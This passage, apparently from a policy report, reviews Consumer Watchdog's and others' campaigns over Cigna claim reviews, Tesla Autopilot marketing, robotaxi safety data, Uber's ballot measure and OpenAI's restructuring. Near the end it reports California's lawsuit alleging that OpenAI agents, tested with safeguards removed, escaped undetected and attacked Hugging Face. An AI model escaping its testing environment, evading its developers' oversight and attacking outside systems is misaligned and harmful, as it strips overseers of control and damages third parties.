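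Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said that PxDx was a simple code-matching tool that did not use artificial intelligence, that it helped pay doctors faster, and that the reviews took place after treatment and so did not deny anyone care. The last point is fair, although a patient can still be left with the bill. The complaint that doctors signed decisions they had not made applies whether or not the software counts as artificial intelligence.

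Consumer Watchdog took the case from TechEquity's comments on the privacy agency's rules. Consumer Watchdog's own proposal, to keep insurance within those rules, would probably have done little for Cigna's customers, because the CCPA exempts medical information that federal health privacy law already covers. A separate California law, SB 1120 of 2024, is more useful to them. It requires a licensed clinician to make any decision that care is not medically necessary, based on the patient's own circumstances. But it sets no minimum time for the review, so a regulator would still need records of what the clinician looked at.

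### Tesla's "Autopilot"

Tesla's Autopilot steers the car and controls its speed while the driver watches the road. In May 2018 Consumer Watchdog and the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group in Washington, asked the FTC to investigate how Tesla advertised Autopilot. A week later they made a similar request to the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV). In the groups' announcement (Center for Auto Safety and Consumer Watchdog, 2018), Simpson said the technology could improve safety if Tesla described it responsibly, but added, "Instead it's killing people."

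Neither agency acted, and the Center for Auto Safety and Consumer Watchdog appealed to both again in July 2019. Their letter to the DMV, *Request for Investigation of Deceptive and Unfair Practices in Advertising and Marketing* (2019), described a Tesla video that opened with the claim that the person in the driver's seat was there only for legal reasons. It also described a television interview in which Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, took both hands off the wheel, although the owner's manual required drivers to keep their hands on it.

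The best evidence in the letter was a survey of more than 2,000 drivers by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group funded by insurers. It found that 48% thought it safe to take their hands off the wheel while using a system called "Autopilot". No more than 33% thought so for any of the names of four similar systems from other manufacturers. This supports the complaint about the name, though it doesn't show what Tesla owners believed after using the car. The groups also blamed Tesla's marketing for three deaths, but their evidence for this was much weaker, and they wrote that nobody could know exactly what the drivers had been doing just before they crashed.

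In November 2023, the DMV filed the accusations it eventually took to a hearing, over statements Tesla had made since May 2021. The Los Angeles Times' *Tesla's response to the DMV's false-advertising allegations* (2023) reports that Tesla said the department had known about the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" for years and had implicitly approved them. Tesla also claimed a First Amendment right to use the names. It was thus using the DMV's slowness in its defence, five years after Consumer Watchdog had asked the department to act.

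An administrative law judge rejected the defence in November 2025 and proposed suspending Tesla's licences to make and sell cars in California for 30 days. The DMV accepted the findings on 16 December but reduced the penalty (California DMV, *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law*, 2025). It put the manufacturing suspension on hold permanently and gave Tesla 60 days to address its use of "Autopilot" or lose its dealer licence for a month. Tesla had already changed the other name to "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)". It then stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing and avoided any suspension (California DMV, *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension*, 2026).

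Seven and a half years after the first complaint, Tesla had to change its wording but lost no days of sales. In February 2026, it asked a Los Angeles court to throw out the order, which it said "wrongfully and baselessly" labelled it a false advertiser (Konnath, 2026, *Tesla Says Calif. DMV 'Baselessly' Called It A False Advertiser*).

In October 2026 a federal appeals court stopped Californians from suing as a class over Tesla's self-driving claims, according to Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims* (2026). Law360's *9th Circ. Decertifies Tesla 'Full Self-Driving' False Ad Classes* reports that the judges found no proof that all the customers had seen the same statement on Tesla's website. Consumer groups have a strong reason to go to a regulator, even a slow one, because the DMV did not have to show who had read which page.

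### Robotaxi permits and test reports

A robotaxi company in California needs permission from the DMV to operate on public roads, and from the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) to charge passengers. In August 2023 the CPUC voted 3–1 to let Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, and Cruise, owned by General Motors, sell driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. Consumer Watchdog objected that the companies' safety records were incomplete. It also complained that John Reynolds, a commissioner who voted in favour, had been a lawyer for Cruise.

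A crash that October helped Consumer Watchdog's argument. A human driver knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise car, which hit her and then dragged her about 20 feet. The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later. Consumer Watchdog's *License to Kill* (2026) called the DMV "toothless" and said the agency had acted only because Cruise misled investigators. But the DMV said it had also suspended the permits because the cars were not safe for the public.

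The group has also often used the reports that companies file on their tests. These list "disengagements", which occur when the automated system fails or the human in the test car takes over for safety. In the 2025 reports, Waymo had 174 disengagements in 3,346,709 miles, or one every 19,234 miles. Nuro, which makes the self-driving system for Uber's planned robotaxis, had 244 in 157,561 miles, or one every 646 miles. Consumer Watchdog concluded that Nuro's car couldn't go 700 miles without human intervention, and presented the figure as evidence of danger.

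A disengagement count shows how often automated driving stopped during tests, not how often the car would have crashed if nobody had taken over. A company that tells its test drivers to take control at the first doubt will report more disengagements than one that tells them to wait, though it may well be more careful. A company trying new software in heavy traffic will also look worse than one repeating an easy route. And the reports leave out Waymo's commercial trips, which have no driver to take over.

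For the same reason, a change from one year to the next is hard to interpret. Nuro averaged 2,044 miles per disengagement in 2024. Schultz (2026), in *Inside Uber's $77 million plan to rewrite the California constitution*, described the later drop as a 68% fall in reliability, but it could also mean that Nuro had started harder tests. The drop is a good reason to ask Nuro what happened, but the company's low mileage is a better reason for caution because it leaves outsiders with little evidence.

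Crash rates are a better measure of safety, and Waymo's are good. In a peer-reviewed 2025 article, the company's researchers compared its crashes over 56.7 million driverless miles with those of human drivers in the same cities. They took Waymo's crashes from reports it must file with the federal government and the human ones from police records, adjusting for the streets Waymo uses and for minor crashes that people never report. Waymo had 85% fewer crashes involving serious injury. The company later reported a reduction of about 90% over 127 million miles, up to September 2025.

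Waymo produced these comparisons and chose the human benchmark, so Consumer Watchdog is right to want independent comparisons. A joint study by Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re used a different method, counting insurance claims over 25.3 million miles, and found 92% fewer injury claims than among human drivers. That study was not independent either, but a biased benchmark is unlikely to explain a gap this large.

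The group relied instead on a 2016 study by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, which found that a company might need to drive hundreds of millions of miles to demonstrate safety. Americans have a little over one road death per 100 million miles, so human drivers would be expected to have only one or two over 127 million miles, and a robotaxi company could easily have none by luck. Serious injuries are much more common, so that mileage is enough to show a difference. Consumer Watchdog's March 2026 claim that no company had driven enough to prove its cars safer than people was therefore right about deaths but wrong about serious injuries.

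Consumer Watchdog's complaint about remote staff is stronger, because crash rates don't measure the problem. During a San Francisco power cut in December 2025, Waymo cars stopped in the street, blocking junctions and obstructing emergency crews. Some of the workers who advise such cars are as far away as the Philippines, and the group objected that California did not require them to hold a driving licence. Waymo said its own staff must have one. Consumer Watchdog also wanted companies to disclose how many cars each worker looks after and what happens if the connection fails.

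### Uber's ballot measure

Waymo's record is also weak evidence about the cars Uber plans to use. Uber tested its own self-driving cars until 2018, when one killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, with a human safety driver behind the wheel. It later sold the business and now plans to offer rides in other companies' cars. By August 2026 it had these cars in seven cities and expected to spend more than $10 billion on the effort, according to *'They've Had Their Fair Share of Issues'* (Yildirim, 2026).

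In October 2025, Uber's lawyers submitted a ballot initiative to change the California constitution's rules on car crash lawsuits. According to the California Legislative Analyst's Office's *A.G. File No. 2025-022* (2025), a client whose lawyer took a share of the winnings would have to keep at least 75% after litigation costs. Lawyers usually take about a third.

The measure also limited what courts could award for medical bills. Many crash victims get treatment "on a lien", which means the doctor waits until the case ends to be paid. The limit for these bills was generally 125% of the rate paid by Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people. Victims would also have needed stronger proof that such treatment was necessary.

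Court and Nick Rowley, a trial lawyer, argued against the measure in a CalMatters op-ed, *Uber's ballot measure would protect rideshare companies, not riders, from safety lapses* (2026). They argued that the medical bills would have to come out of the lawyer's 25%, so a lawyer would earn nothing from a $1 million case with bills of more than $250,000 and would never take it. Nathan Click, the spokesman for the measure's campaign, told the Daily Journal, a legal newspaper, that the measure "doesn't require or even suggest" this.

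The two readings give very different results. Suppose a victim wins $1 million and owes doctors $200,000, leaving litigation costs aside:

| Who gets the money | Typical fee today | Uber's reading | Court's reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyer | $333,000 | $250,000 | $50,000 |
| Doctors | $200,000 | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| Victim | $467,000 | $550,000 | $750,000 |

Uber said it had copied the language of California's fee limits for medical malpractice, under which clients pay medical bills from their own share. But those limits cap what the lawyer collects, while Uber's measure guaranteed what the client keeps, and the client arguably doesn't keep money that goes to a doctor. Judges would probably have had to decide which reading was right. Court didn't need to win this point, because even on Uber's reading lawyers would have lost a quarter of their usual fee, and the state's analysts expected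 them to turn down some cases as a result.

Court then connected the measure to robotaxis. It covered any claim arising from the "use" of a car, including claims that the car itself was defective, and Uber was putting it to voters just as its partners' vehicles were due on California roads. Court called it a "naked power grab by Uber to remove liability for its robotaxis". Uber's spokesman, Zahid Arab, responded that people could still sue for negligence or a defective product, and that the measure changed only how they and their lawyers divided the money (Chen, 2026, *Uber-backed ballot measure sparks car crash payout debate*).

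Both men overstated their case. Besides dividing money, the measure reduced what victims could win for medical care. But it removed nobody's liability and did not mention automated driving. Consumer Watchdog's main example of what was at stake was a $243 million verdict against Tesla over a fatal Autopilot crash in Florida. Most of that sum was punitive damages, which Uber's measure did not cap, and many lawyers would still take such a case for a quarter of the award.

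The danger was greater in ordinary cases. Someone who blames a robotaxi's software for a broken leg needs expensive experts to prove it, and the lawyer who pays them gets nothing back if the case fails. With a smaller fee for winning, fewer lawyers would take that risk. Matthew Wansley, a law professor who specialises in automated vehicles and is outside the campaign, made a sounder version of Court's argument. He told Schultz that the measure would "reduce liability across the board" and weaken the pressure on companies to make the technology safer.

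Click attacked Consumer Watchdog as a "secret dark money group" working for "the ambulance lawyers lobby". Court described himself to the Daily Journal as an "ally" of plaintiffs' lawyers, though he had no direct part in their campaign. His group also endorsed their rival measure, which would have made ride companies more liable for sexual assaults. The op-ed had introduced Rowley only as "a trial lawyer and author". By April 2026 the California Secretary of State's *Official Top Funders* (2026) listed him among the rival measure's main backers. None of this makes Court's reading of Uber's text wrong, but readers of the op-ed should have known about Rowley's stake.

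Uber and the lawyers agreed on a bill, SB 623, in June 2026, so voters never had to choose between their measures. By then, Uber had put about $78 million into its campaign and the lawyers had raised about $77 million for theirs. Governor Newsom signed the bill, and Uber's side withdrew its initiative on 25 June, according to the California Secretary of State (2026). The bill does not change lawyers' fees. It limits what doctors can charge on a lien only in cases involving ride companies, and it requires those companies to check their drivers' backgrounds every year. It applies to accidents after 1 January 2027, as the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom blesses Uber ballot measure truce* reported.

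Consumer Watchdog said the deal "strikes a fair balance". Court told CalMatters (2026) that it "doesn't do harm to the average Uber rider (who has health insurance)". Riders without insurance are the most likely to need treatment on a lien. Consumer Watchdog had warned six months earlier, in *Uber's Lump Of Coal*, that limits on medical awards would hurt them. The bill limits that harm to a much smaller group. A pedestrian or passenger hurt by a robotaxi can still offer a lawyer the usual one-third fee.

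## Appeals to California officials over OpenAI

Court and Consumer Watchdog seem to have played little part in the dispute over OpenAI. Neither signed the main petition asking California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to stop the company's restructuring. They also don't appear to have supported AB 501, a 2025 bill to block the restructuring, or taken a position on OpenAI's 2026 ballot measure about children and chatbots.

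Other groups led these campaigns, including some of Consumer Watchdog's allies on surveillance pricing. TechEquity and the western branch of the grocery workers' union signed the petition. Public Citizen, a national consumer group based in Washington, sent Bonta a series of letters. Its co-president, Robert Weissman, had co-written the review of *Corporateering*, but Public Citizen and Consumer Watchdog are separate organisations.

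### Why the attorney general could act

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit to develop AI for the public's benefit. Its founding certificate declared its property "irrevocably dedicated" to its charitable purposes. In California this creates a charitable trust, a legal duty to use a charity's assets only for its stated purpose. A charity has no shareholders who can sue if its directors misuse its money, so the attorney general enforces the trust for the public. The attorney general can demand documents, question people under oath and take the charity to court.

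OpenAI had incorporated the nonprofit in Delaware, whose attorney general also had to review the restructuring. But the San Francisco Foundation's *Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) argued that California had the stronger claim over the assets, because OpenAI had always been headquartered there and had built its wealth there.

The groups that petitioned Bonta had none of the rights that intervenors have in an insurance rate case. Bloomberg Law's *Block OpenAI For-Profit Conversion, California Petitioners Urge* (2025) described their petition as a formal step that would require Bonta to respond, but he could still negotiate with OpenAI without them.

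Their main precedent was Blue Cross of California, a nonprofit health insurer that moved its assets into a for-profit subsidiary in the 1990s. It then gave more than $3 billion in stock to two foundations, according to Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025). One of them, the California Endowment, signed the petition about OpenAI.

Blue Cross is a good precedent for how to treat OpenAI's charitable assets, because OpenAI also grew with the help of tax-exempt donations, and investors had no right to the value it built up as a charity. Blue Cross is a weaker precedent for who should control the company. A foundation can use an insurer's shares to pay for clinics no matter who runs the insurer. But OpenAI's purpose was to make a powerful technology safe, and a charity may not be able to do that through grants once it has given up control of the technology.

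### Control or money

In 2019 OpenAI moved its staff and research into a for-profit subsidiary to raise money from investors. The nonprofit's board stayed in charge, and the first investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in. In December 2024 OpenAI proposed turning the subsidiary into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public benefit alongside shareholders' interests. The nonprofit would have lost control of the company and spent its money on charitable work in areas like health care and education.

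Opponents of the plan wanted different things. Not For Private Gain (2025), a campaign whose supporters included former OpenAI staff, wanted the nonprofit to keep control. The San Francisco Foundation and about 60 other petitioners were willing to let OpenAI convert if it paid for the charity's assets. Fred Blackwell, the foundation's chief executive, said in KQED's *Calls Grow for OpenAI to Make Good on Its Promises* that they were "not opposed to any conversion of nonprofit to for-profit". The petitioners asked Bonta to value the assets at no less than $97.4 billion, the amount Elon Musk and other investors had offered for them in February 2025, and to transfer them to charities independent of OpenAI. Public Citizen also wanted the money to go to an independent charity and, in *OpenAI Restructuring Plan Must Require Payback of Assets' Value to Independent Charity*, opposed paying it to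 the existing nonprofit.

The petitioners had good reason to doubt that the nonprofit's formal control of OpenAI would work in practice. In November 2023 its board fired OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, for not being candid with it. Altman returned within days, and most of the directors who had voted to fire him left the board. The petitioners blamed this reversal on people with a financial interest in OpenAI, though most of the company's staff had also threatened to leave. However, many petitioners ran the kind of foundations or charities that might receive some of the money.

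On 24 March 2025, Assemblymember Diane Papan put forward AB 501, which briefly offered another way to stop the plan. According to Bloomberg Law's *California Bill Would Block OpenAI From For-Profit Conversion* (2025), the bill would have barred startup nonprofits with at least $100 million in revenue over any five years from becoming businesses or selling more than $100 million of their assets. Ten days later, Papan replaced the whole text with rules on aircraft liens. Her office told KQED that the subject was complex and needed more time. Gary Marcus, an AI researcher and critic of OpenAI, suspected that lobbyists were behind the change but offered no direct evidence.

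In May 2025 OpenAI dropped its plan to end the nonprofit's control. Its lawyers then replied to the petition in a letter to Bonta dated 15 May. OpenAI (2025) maintained that its charitable mission "has remained its North Star" and that the nonprofit would control the new company and be a large shareholder in it. This met much of the demand for control but not the demand for independence, since the nonprofit would still be OpenAI's own. *What OpenAI Told California's Attorney General*, written for Obsolete by the journalist who obtained the letter, concluded that the company most feared anything that slowed its fundraising. Fortune reported that OpenAI had to finish restructuring by the end of the year to receive all of a $40 billion investment led by the Japanese company SoftBank.

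### The October 2025 settlement

Bonta and Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, let the restructuring go ahead on 28 October 2025. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation and received about 26% of the new company, worth some $130 billion, as CalMatters (2025) reported. The foundation appoints and can remove the company's directors. Its safety committee can stop a model's release, and the company's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits, on safety questions. OpenAI also promised Bonta that it would stay in California.

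Bonta won these terms without going to court, and they left the foundation much better off than OpenAI's first plan would have. Not For Private Gain pointed out that under that plan, the nonprofit would have been entirely separate and had no explicit role in AI safety.

The price is harder to judge. The foundation's stake was worth a third more than the petitioners' minimum of $97.4 billion, but OpenAI's value had risen since Musk's group bid that amount. At the time of the bid, the company was reportedly worth about $300 billion, so the bid was roughly 32% of its value, compared with the 26% stake the foundation received. Musk's group was also bidding for control, which the foundation kept. The smaller stake may therefore be a fair price, but only if the foundation's control is real.

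Critics doubted the foundation's independence from the company. According to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* (2026), the foundation shares all but one of its board members with the company, so most of the people with the power to remove the company's directors are those directors. Judith Bell of the San Francisco Foundation told CalMatters that there were "a bazillion conflicts of interest here". In September 2025, before the settlement, Public Citizen's *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings* urged both attorneys general to reject a plan to give the nonprofit a $100 billion stake. It argued that OpenAI had been run as a for-profit business since at least November 2023.

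The most serious objection to the settlement is that nonprofit directors who also sit on the company's board are less likely to try to overrule the chief executive, whatever powers the settlement gives them. The nonprofit's directors tried to do so in 2023.

### Reopening the deal and suing over Hugging Face

Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's change of direction went to trial in spring 2026 and made many internal messages public. On 6 May the petitioners, now campaigning as EyesOnOpenAI, asked Bonta to revisit the settlement. In the Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026), they cited text messages between Altman and two Microsoft executives as reason to ask whether Microsoft had hand-picked OpenAI's board. They wanted an independent valuation of the nonprofit's assets before OpenAI sold shares to the public, and a review of whether the foundation was independent enough to oversee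 those assets.

The request for a valuation was reasonable whether or not Musk had a good case, because a court could reject a donor's claims without deciding whether the foundation had received a fair share. Timing also mattered, because giving the foundation a larger stake would be much harder once the public had bought shares. Bonta does not appear to have reopened the deal.

Bonta sued OpenAI six months later, on different grounds. In July 2026, AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Bonta opened an investigation, served a subpoena in September, and announced the lawsuit on 15 November in the California Department of Justice's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026).

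The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* describes an attack by hundreds of agents that lasted about two and a half days. It alleges that OpenAI had deliberately removed safeguards while testing models it knew to be dangerous, and that the testing environment was flawed and exploitable. It also alleges that OpenAI missed signs in the weeks before the attack that its agents had escaped and, by its own account, learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it days later. The state wants penalties and a court order to remove the danger.

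The suit is based on California's laws against unfair business practices and public nuisances, so Bonta does not have to prove that anyone misused charitable assets. But the foundation is a defendant alongside the company, and the suit is relevant to the settlement, which relied on the foundation's safety committee to stop dangerous releases. In this case OpenAI had not released the models and, if the state is right, did not know what the models were doing. The committee can block a release, but it can do little about an attack that happens during testing and is not reported to it.

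### The ballot measure on children and chatbots

In autumn 2025 Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that advises parents on media and technology, proposed a ballot initiative on children's use of AI. Governor Newsom had just vetoed a similar bill that OpenAI had lobbied against, according to KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety Ballot*. In December OpenAI filed a rival ballot measure that largely repeated a law Newsom had already signed. OpenAI's measure would have required chatbot providers to have a procedure for users with suicidal thoughts and to remind people every three hours that they were talking to an AI.

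OpenAI and Common Sense Media merged their measures in January 2026 into the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act, which would have required companies to estimate users' ages, offer parental controls, submit to independent safety audits and stop aiming advertisements at children. Common Sense Media (2026), which wrote the text, called it the most comprehensive effort of its kind in the nation. But the merged version left out two of the group's original proposals, bans on smartphones in schools and on children using chatbots capable of sexual talk, according to Redwood City Pulse's *OpenAI, children’s advocates join forces on initiative to protect kids from chatbots* (2026).

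On 4 February leaders of eight advocacy groups, not including Consumer Watchdog, sent state legislators a list of objections. Bennett, Haworth and colleagues (2026) argued that the measure defined "severe harms" as physical injuries, so a chatbot that left a child deeply depressed but physically unhurt would not count. Only the attorney general could have enforced the new rules. The penalties were $1,000 per violation, or $10,000 for wilful violations. By the advocates' reading, they applied only to procedural failures, such as skipping an audit, and not to the harm a company's chatbot did to a child.

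The measure also appeared to ban class actions over any harm AI did to children, even those brought under other laws. Families could apparently still have sued individually, so the advocates overstated its effect when they wrote that it would effectively shield companies from liability. But few families can afford to sue OpenAI alone. The measure would also have stopped anyone from using a breach of its rules as grounds for an unfair business practice claim, the kind Bonta later made over Hugging Face.

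They were probably wrong to argue that OpenAI would escape the measure's privacy rules because it was a nonprofit and the rules covered only businesses under the CCPA. A for-profit corporation has run OpenAI's business since the restructuring.

Bennett and colleagues also objected that the legislature could change the measure only by a supermajority and to further its purposes. Consumer Watchdog has defended the same kind of clause in Proposition 103 for decades. Such a clause protects a law from lobbyists but also makes it hard to strengthen. That is a particular problem for chatbot laws, because chatbots change much faster than car insurance.

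The sponsors reportedly put the measure on hold after meeting its opponents in February, and took the issue to the legislature. In March a wider coalition, including EPIC (2026), asked OpenAI to withdraw the measure completely. The coalition wrote that "a company with this record does not get to write the rules," noting that at least seven families had sued OpenAI over suicides and psychiatric hospitalisations, and that by the company's own count more than a million people a week talked to ChatGPT about suicidal thoughts. That figure shows how much depends on the rules for such conversations, though not that ChatGPT makes people suicidal.

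On 28 August OpenAI (2026) wrote to Newsom in support of SB 1119, a bill on children and companion chatbots. The bill's authors included Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, one of the legislators to whom the eight advocates had sent their objections.
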